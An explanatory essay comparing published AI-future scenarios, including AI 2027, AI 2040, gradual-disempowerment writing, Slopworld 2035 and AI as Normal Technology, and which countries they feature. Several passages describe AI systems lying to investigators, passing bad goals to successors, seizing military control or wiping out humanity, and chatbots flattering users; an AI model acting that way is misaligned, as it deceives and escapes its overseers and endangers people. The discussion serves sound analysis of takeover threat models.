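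If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share memories. Investigators question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. OpenBrain goes back to an AI that reasons in readable English, and the president transfers much of its American rivals' computing power to the company. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, this time under human control. By 2030 there are cures for many diseases and a world government under obvious American influence. The scenario leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its power.

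The supposed slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months, but the vote changes who controls the system. The vote can settle the long-run outcome because of two further claims in the story. The first is that an AI with bad goals can pass them on to a more powerful successor, after which people can't correct the mistake. If Agent-4 were trustworthy, a vote to continue would not be fatal. The second is that a rival follows so closely that waiting seems dangerous. If DeepCent were five years behind, the committee could pause with little risk.

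Speed makes both problems worse, because at a multiplier of 50, about four years' worth of normal progress in algorithms happens during a month's delay. Fast takeoffs and decisive moments probably go together so often because a single meeting can come too late or just in time when a great deal happens in a few weeks.

But the story has other turning points besides the vote. In the race ending, China offers major concessions in November 2027 in return for a pause, and the president refuses. Kokotajlo and colleagues place humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control in December, two months after the vote. The happier ending also depends on several later developments, including the success of the new safety methods and a mostly fair election. Because the story forks at the vote, that choice stands out more than it might in a historian's account of the same events.

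### A slower story with one agreement

*AI 2040*, which the same group published in July 2026 as a recommendation, keeps the decisive moment but drops the fast takeoff. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some writing to the new scenario, explains its reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The story starts much like *AI 2027*. After several alarming incidents, an American president concludes that no country can safely slow down alone and proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts, partly because it also fears losing control and partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.

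Neither side has to trust the other. Few companies can design or make advanced chips, so inspectors can watch the supply of new ones. Sales records and data centres' enormous power demands help them find existing ones. The group estimates that the two countries could account for 98.5% of existing chips and move them to sites that both can monitor. The two governments then raise the permitted level of AI ability in step.

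Under the treaty, the two countries move fairly quickly to AI at the level of top human experts, and pause there in the mid-2030s. A longer delay would be risky because arms control agreements tend to collapse, a cheating government could make slow progress on the missing 1.5% of chips, and better technology will eventually let people train dangerous systems on modest hardware. For the rest of the decade, the expert-level systems work in guarded data centres on how to make superintelligence safe.

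Life in this slow scenario would still feel very fast. Economic growth reaches triple digits, and a yearly payment to every citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The intelligence explosion still happens, soon after people hand some powers of government to trusted AI in 2040. Alexander explains that this timing is only for "narrative flow", and that if the AI systems advised waiting until 2100, people should wait.

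The agreement settles the outcome only if it lasts for years. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the scenario works mainly through continuing negotiation, in which countries see each other's AI research and discuss banning anything that worries them. A more gradual version of the story might consist mostly of those discussions.

The weaker part of the scenario is that an agreement happens at all. Alexander admits that America is wise "by narrative fiat", although other countries have to behave believably. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Csaba Tóth objects that politicians treat AI and China as separate issues and would need to adopt the AI safety community's view of both before they sought such a deal. He also thinks a worried government might take over the AI companies instead. An unlikely first step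 doesn't make the scenario a worse plan, but it is a reason not to read it as a forecast.

### Where the plot came from

I. J. Good's 1965 description of machines that design better machines already contained the core of these stories, the runaway loop and the problem of control. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

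Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, predicted in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this scenario on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many sources that traded with and copied each other, as it had after the spread of farming and industry. He also expected rapid change, and thought that a new era of growth could double the world economy in weeks or months, but he mainly disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether a single project would win. *AI 2027* falls between the two positions, because OpenBrain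 pulls ahead of most competitors but never gains a decisive lead over DeepCent.

### The case for a fast takeoff

The main argument for a fast takeoff is still Good's loop, and its current version starts with software. A computer can check whether a program works, which gives an AI system a clear signal to learn from. *AI 2027* cites research by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. Kokotajlo and colleagues reasoned that if the trend kept accelerating, by March 2027 AI could succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years.

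AIs can also be copied, so a company that has trained one capable AI can run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas it would have to find and train each additional human expert. In the story's June 2027, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its computing power. The copies work day and night, and copies of later systems share memories.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also argue that physical industry could accelerate. Countries converted car factories to make tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, and a modern car plant produces roughly its own weight in cars in under a year. If superintelligent systems managed factories that built robots, and the robots built more factories, the robot economy might double about once a year. This argument is more speculative than the one about software, because cars don't build car factories, but the early stages of the takeoff don't depend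 on it.

### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

Sceptics usually answer that a process can go only as fast as its slowest part. Let a be the share of research work that AI speeds up, and k how many times faster that share becomes. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ k)

If AI makes 90% of the work 50 times faster and the other 10% stays the same, research as a whole becomes about 8.5 times faster. Even if the 90% took no time, the speed-up could not exceed 10. Research could reach Agent-4's multiplier of 50 only if no more than 2% of the original work remained at its old pace.

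*AI 2027* accounts for this objection. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times normal speed, but they make progress only four times faster because experiments still need chips. The later rise to 50 times must therefore come largely from better judgement about which experiments to run, so that the company learns more from each unit of computing power. Whether judgement can replace experiments to that extent is one of the main disputed questions in the debate, and there is little direct evidence because nobody has yet observed research by systems like Agent-4.

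*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, by a software developer, argues from experience that relationships and processes limit organisations, since writing features is quick but deciding which ones to write is hard. The developer considers even the scenario's 50% speed-up in early 2026 too fast, and would move the point where most of OpenBrain's staff become useless from 2027 to decades later. They call the scenario realistic apart from a few "fast-forward" moments. They also have a smaller doubt about the committee vote, because they have never seen the White House spot a problem, assemble ten people and hold a vote within a month.

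This experience is most relevant to the early stages, when people still manage the AI systems and a badly run company would waste much of the systems' output. It is less relevant to a company made up mostly of AI copies. The estimate of decades also has no derivation, and a commenter reasonably asks why the delay should be decades rather than years or centuries.

AI abilities may also arrive unevenly. The online essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* suggests that AI could become a superhuman mathematician or scientist without being superhuman at everything else. Its author expects ability to increase gradually, with weaker systems changing the world and making it more resilient before anything can permanently disempower humanity. Any single moment would then be less decisive, because the slower pace would give many people and institutions time to respond.

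Slow adoption is only an indirect objection to the early takeoff in *AI 2027*, which happens inside one company. Hospitals, schools and government departments may take years to use a new technology well, but in the story OpenBrain's research keeps accelerating even though the company keeps Agent-2 from the public and the Department of Defense is slow to integrate its products. Adoption matters much more from 2028, when the story depends on governments trusting AI with weapons and the economy building robots at enormous speed. A reader could accept the fast takeoff and still think its effects would take much longer to reach the rest of the world than the scenario describes.

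### Does the leader take everything?

A fast takeoff could make a small lead very valuable. If algorithmic progress runs at 50 times its ordinary speed, a two-month lead equals more than eight years of ordinary progress, and an army with technology eight years ahead might have a large advantage. Officials in *AI 2027* worry that a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenceless. This fear is enough to drive a race, even if it proves exaggerated.

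Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, challenges this reasoning in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that technology powerful enough to let an AI destroy humanity would also give defenders abilities far beyond today's, and that the scenario lets only one side benefit. He thinks the biological attack in the race ending would be far less certain to succeed if both sides had advanced tools.

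In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter invites Vitalik Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, with a page on where the story changes and up to three more on how the takeover fails. The commenter predicts that he would have trouble doing so. For example, if his version included software that helped people resist the AI's persuasion, he would have to explain how that software got built when leaders already trusted the AI.

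That is a fair test of whether a particular defence makes sense, because defenders have to get their tools from somewhere, but it is a poorer test of how likely a takeover is to fail. Defence might consist of many partial measures by people who barely know of each other, such as better air filters in one country and stricter server security in another. That would be hard to describe in a four-page story, however likely it was.

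## What has been written about gradual and ordinary AI futures

Many writers have described futures without a fast takeoff or a single turning point, but they disagree about how such futures end. In a gradual catastrophe, people lose control of society through a long series of small steps. In gradual mediocrity, AI remains fairly weak, but people trust it too much and the services they depend on get worse. In ordinary adaptation, people and institutions adjust to AI as they adjusted to electricity or the internet. All three move more slowly than *AI 2027*, but a gradual catastrophe can end as badly as any takeover, so it is misleading to group them together as the calm alternative.

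### Gradual catastrophe

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects that a real AI disaster would probably look different from the stereotype, in which a malicious machine surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. He starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because trial and error won't show whether the help succeeded. Similarly, reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime.

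Machine learning widens this gap because it tries a huge number of strategies and keeps those that score well. Companies and governments already favour measurable targets, and AI would make them far better at hitting those targets. People's discussions about what kind of future they want would then have less and less effect. The targets would also drift away from what they were supposed to stand for. Profits, for example, could keep rising after customers had stopped getting anything they valued.

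The second half of Christiano's essay describes a more abrupt scenario. Training may produce AI systems that try to expand their own influence, and such systems could come to dominate and cause sudden breakdowns. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he said people couldn't simply undo the changes because by then the AI systems would together be much more powerful than humans, would be doing nearly all the work, and would not want to go back.

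Even the slow half of *What failure looks like* (2019) may be less slow than it seems. In the comments on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that the wording hid the fact that AI systems would end up controlling all military force, and pointed to a *Vox* article whose writer seemed to have missed this. Christiano agreed that he had communicated the end state badly. He added that the period he described "could be pretty brief", and that he expected a robot takeover soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year. The essay seems gradual partly because it concentrates on the time when people could still have changed course.

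Shulman also doubted that the world would stay in a halfway state for long. If people had fairly trustworthy AI, he argued, they would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would lose control almost completely. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* likewise questions whether the slow half is likely enough to worry about, although its author calls none of the objections decisive.

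In the same comments, Christiano wrote that in his median outcome people avoid catastrophe. The essay describes what would happen if they failed, not how likely he thought failure was. Far more people have probably read the essay than the comments, and they could easily conclude that he expected catastrophe.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a different mechanism, which would work even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well mainly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People usually earn the money they spend by working. If AI did that work more cheaply, most people would lose their main source of income, and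 companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

A government needs citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Many governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing recruits. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and relied on machines for its defence would have fewer reasons to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its income from something like oil and so depends less on its citizens. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a windfall, but its government still needs people to work and pay taxes.

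The paper makes a similar argument about culture. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, which limited how much damage they could do. If AI systems also created and passed on ideas, an ideology could spread even while it ruined the people who believed it.

People would probably notice some of this, but competition would make it hard to stop. A company that insisted on careful human oversight would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that did so might fall behind its rivals. Remedies could also backfire. If the state supported unemployed people from the profits of AI, they would come to depend on a state that needed them less and less.

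Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two levels of disempowerment by severity. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today and still hold elections, but they have little influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food or housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete. If that is right, the early part of a gradual catastrophe could look much like a successful ordinary future.

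Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such accounts leave out conflict: their feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is only partly fair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which considers resistance. It suggests that companies would use their wealth to sway voters and politicians, and that AI surveillance could help a state break up protests before they grew. But it explains why resistance might fail in general terms and does not describe a particular attempt, whereas a dated story would have to say who protested, what they demanded and how they lost.

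Jedlička also thinks that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". A gradual story revised to answer his criticism might therefore include strikes, reversals and political crises, which would make it considerably more dramatic.

### Gradual mediocrity

titotal's *Slopworld 2035* describes harm from AI that is not very good. A corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm, dismisses 99% of the architects and lets customers design buildings by talking to a chatbot. A developer uses it for a block of flats. The chatbot never warns him that an idea is bad, and the design has no boiler room. The windows let in too much heat in summer, and black mould grows because the ventilation suits a drier climate. The developer still earns more than he would have with architects, since the design was so cheap. His tenants put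 up with the defects because a housing shortage leaves them little choice.

The same thing then happens in medicine, education and government. Customers can't tell good work from work that only looks good, and investors cover the losses in the hope that AI will improve. Companies have dismissed many of the experts who could have pointed out the mistakes, and the public has learned to distrust the rest. Eventually an AI warning system mistakes escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war. Most of the story is a slow decline, but a researcher who classified it by its last event would call it a sudden catastrophe.

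Titotal considers the story very unlikely, because the public already dislikes technology companies and would probably demand regulation long before things got so bad. The story's advantage over the usual takeover story is that AI only has to be good enough to fool people. Better AI might not solve the problem if people's trust in it grew faster than its abilities. The plot assumes that progress remains slow outside fields with plenty of training data, but a reader who doubts this can still accept the point about misplaced trust.

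### Ordinary adaptation

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case for an ordinary AI future in *AI as Normal Technology*, which is an argument rather than a story. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming a separate species to be feared or worshipped. They present this view as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

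Their argument depends on separating the stages by which a technology reaches the world. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion, and give examples:

- Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns a method into a product, such as an AI code editor.
- Diffusion begins with early adoption, when individuals use the product to make simple apps, for instance. Adaptation follows, as organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology.

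Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better AI model directly speeds up only the first. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks of the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up published five months after the essay, that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which gives society many chances to intervene. They don't expect self-improving AI to remove the obstacles, because most of them are outside the AI systems.

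The second part of the original essay comes closest to describing a future. In the passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog, people and organisations mostly remain in control, and a growing part of everyone's job is to work with AI and supervise it. But there are no characters or dated events.

This picture conflicts with *Gradual Disempowerment*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a large part of human work, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put companies that pay people to keep control at a disadvantage. The disagreement depends more on whether human supervision remains worth its cost than on how fast AI spreads, since AI could displace people over fifty years as well as over five. Companies have a reason to keep their supervisors if supervised AI makes fewer expensive mistakes, but not if it is merely slower.

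The name has caused some confusion. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan's comments as predicting that AI will gradually become able, over a few decades, to replace people in much of what they do. The post argues that "normal" is the wrong word if he does mean that. The guide replies to such readers that normal technologies can have large and unpredictable effects. For example, few observers expected AI companions to become so common, or chatbots to harm some users by flattering them.

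Narayanan and Kapoor also explain in the guide why they don't write scenarios. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be much like 2025. Asked about 2035 or 2045, they declined to give a concrete picture. They compare the task to forecasting at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They think that very different futures are possible depending on political and institutional choices, and that scenario forecasting makes sense only to people who already think as the *AI 2027* team does.

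This position is consistent, but it gives readers less to check. A story with dates can be checked against events month by month, whereas a prediction of slow change is hard to test in its early years unless change comes suddenly. The position also creates a selection effect unrelated to a taste for drama. If the people most convinced of an ordinary future see no point in narrating one, few such narratives will exist, however likely that future is.

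The essay's authors call it the most influential thing either of them had done, and they report a surge of interest after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. They found this odd because their argument allows for rapid progress in AI, so a disappointing product does not support it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to a wish that it were true. If that is even partly right, texts can circulate because they comfort readers as well as because they alarm them.

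*Five Worlds of AI*, a blog post by Aaronson and Barak, describes two ordinary futures. In one, AI-Fizzle, AI soon "runs out of steam", perhaps because reliable systems need so much data and computing power that human workers remain cheaper for most jobs. AI still raises productivity, but people look back on it as a disappointment, much as they do on nuclear power. They don't use AI where its weaknesses mean it isn't worth the money, whereas people in titotal's *Slopworld 2035* use it anyway.

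In Futurama, AI is as important as the Industrial Revolution, but it remains a tool and does more good than harm. A third world, AI-Dystopia, has much the same technology, but it brings mass surveillance and job losses while a small elite grows rich. Aaronson and Barak note that people might disagree about which of these two worlds a given future belongs to, so whether a future counts as ordinary can depend on who is judging. The two remaining worlds contain superintelligent AI, which creates a utopia in one and wipes out humanity in the other. Aaronson and Barak give no probabilities or dates for any of the five worlds.

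### Which gradual futures are scarce?

The answer depends on whether one counts arguments or stories.

| Text | Kind of future | Form | Dated events |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | Catastrophe | Essay | None |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Catastrophe | Research paper | None |
| *Slopworld 2035* | Mediocrity, then nuclear war | Short story with commentary | Few |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Ordinary | Essay | None |
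| *Five Worlds of AI*, AI-Fizzle and Futurama | Ordinary | Brief sketches | None |
| Slow Burn | Close to ordinary | Short official scenario | To 2030 |
| *A History of the Future* | Mixed | Narrative | 2025 to 2040 |

Arguments about gradual catastrophe are no longer rare. Jedlička treats them as a new class and names four papers from 2025. In one, Kasirzadeh describes how lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption could accumulate until society collapses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists gradual loss of control among its risks and describes how widespread AI use could leave people unable to afford to live.

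Ordinary expectations also seem common among economists. Narayanan and Kapoor place their own forecast for jobs towards the more aggressive end of what economists who study the subject expect, which implies that many of those economists expect less change. The small, single-product futures in computing research add to the number of ordinary futures that have been written.

A future in which AI stays mediocre may be the kind least often described in full. Sceptics write a good deal about the failures of present AI, but titotal thinks they have little incentive to write about its limits in depth, because they are driven neither by money nor by fear of the apocalypse. Of these texts, only titotal's *Slopworld 2035* shows such failures continuing in a changed society, and even that story ends with a nuclear war.

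Two texts from 2025 and 2026 come closest to describing ordinary life with AI on a dated timeline. *A History of the Future* fits only loosely because it includes a takeoff. Slow Burn, from the British planning document, fits better, but it is short, like the plateau scenarios in some other sets, and its events are ordinary largely because AI progress slows.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a different future, in which AI keeps improving quickly while hospitals, courts and companies take decades to change. None of the British narratives describes such a future. A story about it would need to explain, year by year, what people did with powerful systems that they were slow to adopt. Those years could be eventful enough to narrate, since people would presumably argue about every delay.

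## Which countries appear in AI scenarios

The best-known scenarios follow events in only one or two countries, although hospitals, courts and companies will probably adopt AI at different speeds in different countries. The table below covers eight of the texts compared earlier and lists who makes the main decisions, which governments affect the plot, and whose lives each text describes.

| Text | Main decision-makers | Governments in the plot | People described |
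|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | OpenBrain, the White House, China's leaders and DeepCent | US and China, others briefly | Mostly Americans |
| *AI 2040* | American and Chinese governments | US and China | Mostly Americans |
| *Situational Awareness* | Real American AI companies, then Washington | US and China, with American allies | Hardly anyone |
| *What 2026 looks like* | Technology companies | US, China and Russia, briefly | Internet users, mostly Western |
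| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* | OpenEye, a fictional American company | US and China | Company staff, later the survivors |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Galvanic, a fictional company | None in particular | Humanity as a whole |
| *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* | American companies and investors | US, with India briefly | American office workers |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Nobody in particular | None in particular | Humanity as a whole |

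Where governments compete in these texts, the main rivals are the United States and China. Texts without this rivalry often name no country and refer only to people in general. Citrini Research is an exception, because the economic crisis in its scenario reaches India, where software exporters lose contracts to AI and the rupee falls. The American focus comes partly from the choice of texts, since all eight are in English and most of their authors live in the United States.

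### One rival and many bystanders

At the start of *AI 2027*, China is short of chips. In mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, which comes from smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best. The Chinese leader distrusts software companies and commits to AI only after hawks in his party warn him about the race. Meanwhile, his intelligence services prepare to steal technology that China can't yet build.

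China's most memorable act is stealing Agent-2, but it also asks for restraint more often than any other country. Its diplomats seek an arms control treaty in August 2027 without success, and in October it joins other countries in demanding a pause. It also seeks a mutual slowdown in both endings, but the treaty that stops the arms race comes from a bargain between the US and Chinese AI systems. Someone retelling the plot from memory might well mention the theft and leave out the diplomacy.

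Other countries mostly react:

- Britain has a deal to test OpenBrain's models before deployment. The company decides that internal use doesn't count as deployment, so London remains "in the dark" until America gives its closest intelligence partners limited access to Agent-3.
- Russia tries to steal Agent-2 and fails because it started too late.
- European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India and Israel join them. Some Europeans later call for their own AI project, but Europe's abilities remain "insufficient".
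- Taiwan makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, but its government makes no decision that affects the plot.
- Africa, South America and the Middle East "watch uneasily" in a single sentence about their growing irrelevance.

In *AI 2027*, American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 and China has 10%, which leaves 20% for other countries. That is twice China's share, but nobody uses it for anything that changes the outcome. It is presumably spread among many owners, whereas one company uses almost all of China's.

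In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, the committee that controls the AI considers whose interests it should serve: "All humans, or just Americans?" The members mostly avoid answering. The scenario then describes in one sentence how foreign aid and a basic income end poverty in developing countries.

### An agreement and a contest

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that careless security at American companies could let the Chinese Communist Party get it. He wants the United States to build a lead of perhaps two years so that it has time to be careful in the final stages of development. Britain, Japan and South Korea appear as members of an American-led coalition of democracies, and he warns against building the largest data centres in Middle Eastern dictatorships. These other countries are therefore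 partners, suppliers or security risks, and don't decide how AI develops.

*AI 2040* has the same two main countries, but here a large lead is part of the danger, and China can block the agreement by refusing to sign. The agreement also depends on other countries. If chips are distributed as in *AI 2027*, about a fifth are outside both countries, so a deal covering nearly all existing chips would need the consent of many other governments, or pressure on them.

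Readers also tend to learn about the effects on daily life through American statistics. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, reports that in *AI 2040* only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's individual authors give it a 3–15% chance of happening. They also estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. A story about how two reluctant powers came to agree could be set partly in Tokyo, Brussels or Delhi, where governments might try to persuade them to negotiate.

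### Why two countries might be enough

An author who wants to predict events has good reasons to focus on the United States and China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China about 15%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, but the split is close to the one in *AI 2027*.

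The leading models come from a similar mix of countries. Stanford University's *AI Index 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis with 58 points. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its new model, ahead of two other Chinese models that anyone can download.

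People who want other countries to have more influence often accept that the United States and China lead in AI. In February 2026, India hosted the first global AI summit held in the Global South. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many hoped the summit would help keep the benefits of AI from going mostly to a handful of American and Chinese companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* advises countries such as Japan and South Korea not to aim for self-sufficiency, because they can't match the United States or China across the whole industry.

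### Leverage outside the two rivals

Other countries can still affect what the leaders do. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of those chips. Chatham House, a British research institute, cites both companies as models of what smaller powers might build. It cites Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind, for over $500 million, as a warning. Brookings sees the best opening in robotics and industrial AI, where Europe, Japan and South Korea have factories, engineers and operating data.

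A more ambitious proposal, *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), would have such countries pool their computing power to build models that compete with the best. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries outside the United States and China. Fewer than 87 work in those countries now, because the count includes people who have left, such as a French researcher who has worked in California for twenty years. The proposal depends on persuading many of them to return.

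This leverage matters more in slower scenarios. If ASML stopped its deliveries tomorrow, existing chips would keep running, and in *AI 2027* only nine months pass between the automation of coding and superintelligence. Over twenty years, ASML could help decide who builds several generations of data centres. Regulators also have more influence when companies need to sell their products. European law covers AI that an American company sells in Europe, but applies much less to a system that the company keeps for its own research. A preference for fast takeoffs therefore also favours the countries that already have the chips. Speed can't fully explain which countries appear, though, because *AI 2040* is slow and still depends on two governments.

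Countries with little power over AI can also be affected by it. Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, so a scenario could be right about who builds superintelligence and still omit most of what happens to humanity. This omission matters less in a scenario that ends with everyone's death than in one about jobs, schools or government.

Race stories can also make each country look like a single actor. *AI 2027* does this only partly. Its America has a divided committee, a hostile Congress, opinion polls and a whistleblower. Its China has hawks, doves and eventually safety researchers who frighten the country's leader, but the Chinese public has almost no part in the story until the protests of 2030. Real governments may be even less focused than the scenario's American government. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*,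 Tóth writes that China is clearly America's most important foreign policy challenge, but doubts that this shapes American policy, citing American actions in Iran and Venezuela.

### Whether talk of a race can cause one

The Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead has a reason to spend more, share less and neglect safety. The rival responds in the same way, which seems to confirm the original warning. Such talk also makes it harder to treat AI as a shared problem. They recommend presenting AI as something countries can develop together for everyone's benefit.

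The "missile gap" is a plausible precedent. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. His government soon learned that America was ahead, but expanded the American arsenal anyway. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the belief in an AI race has a similar weakness, because there was little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence.

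One reply is that countries compete over a powerful technology whether or not writers call it a race. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before *AI 2027* or *Situational Awareness* appeared. But American officials and commentators had already talked about an AI race for years, so the order of events can't show whether such talk led to the competition or followed from it. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asserts that visions of AI's future "can drive real-world change", but it doesn't trace any particular policy to a story.

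Race stories also differ in what they encourage. *Situational Awareness* gives readers who are convinced by it a reason to want America to go faster. The race ending of *AI 2027*, in which both countries lose everything, is a reason to want an agreement. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's mechanism therefore fits *Situational Awareness* better, although a careless reader could take the same lesson from either text.

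Later events show both rivalry and cooperation between the United States and China. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* describes an American plan from July 2025, titled *Winning the AI Race*, and a plan for global AI governance that China published three days later. Axios reported that in September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The day after the American announcement, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press.

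The dialogue is evidence against the strongest form of the argument, that race talk prevents cooperation, because the two governments agreed to meet after years of such talk. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that race talk makes cooperation harder. A dialogue doesn't limit anything by itself, and nobody can observe whether it would have started sooner or gone further if people had described AI differently.

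### Futures written elsewhere

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, and Canada's Privy Council Office held a one-day exercise in Ottawa. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five futures that they considered, each set in 2030:

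| Scenario | State of AI | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About today's level, easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but below human level overall | Gradual disempowerment |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Very fast, AI-driven war |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Uncontrollable superintelligence | Human extinction |

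These futures are at least as turbulent as the American ones. Three of the five contain superintelligence, partly because the organisers chose scenarios that would illuminate neglected risks. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite both *AI 2027* and Clymer's takeover story as examples of scenario work, so the organisers had also read the American texts.

The Canadian exercise differs more in how it treats power. It leaves open how many leading developers there will be, whereas the American scenarios usually fix the number in advance. It treats superintelligence controlled by one country as a danger, while the happier ending of *AI 2027* includes a world government under American control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also recommend that, if the leading powers won't cooperate, other governments prepare the basis of an agreement that those powers could join later.

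European authors also tend to ask what their own governments should do. In one scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a company from a single EU country almost catches up with the American and Chinese leaders. *Europe 2031* is gloomier about Europe's present course but rejects the idea that Europeans must become a "permanent underclass". RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* considers it plausible that AI will match people at most economically useful mental work between 2030 and 2040, and examines what this would mean for Europe.

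The well-known book *AI 2041* (2021), by the investor Kai-Fu Lee and the Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan, sets its ten stories in a much wider range of places, including Mumbai, Lagos and Tokyo. In the Mumbai story, an insurance company's AI raises a family's premiums when the daughter grows close to a boy from a lower caste. The harm comes from the company's data and caste prejudice, not from a race between governments. Lee also wrote *AI Superpowers* (2018), one of the best-known books about competition between China and Silicon Valley.

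Few dated scenarios by Indian, African or Latin American authors seem to have reached English-speaking readers. Political commentary gives some idea of what they might contain. Modern Diplomacy's *Beyond the Superpowers* (2026) describes dependence as the main danger for much of the Global South, with data and profits flowing abroad and governments losing room to set their own policies. Its dates come from development plans, in which Indonesia and Vietnam aim to become developed countries by 2045 and India by 2047.

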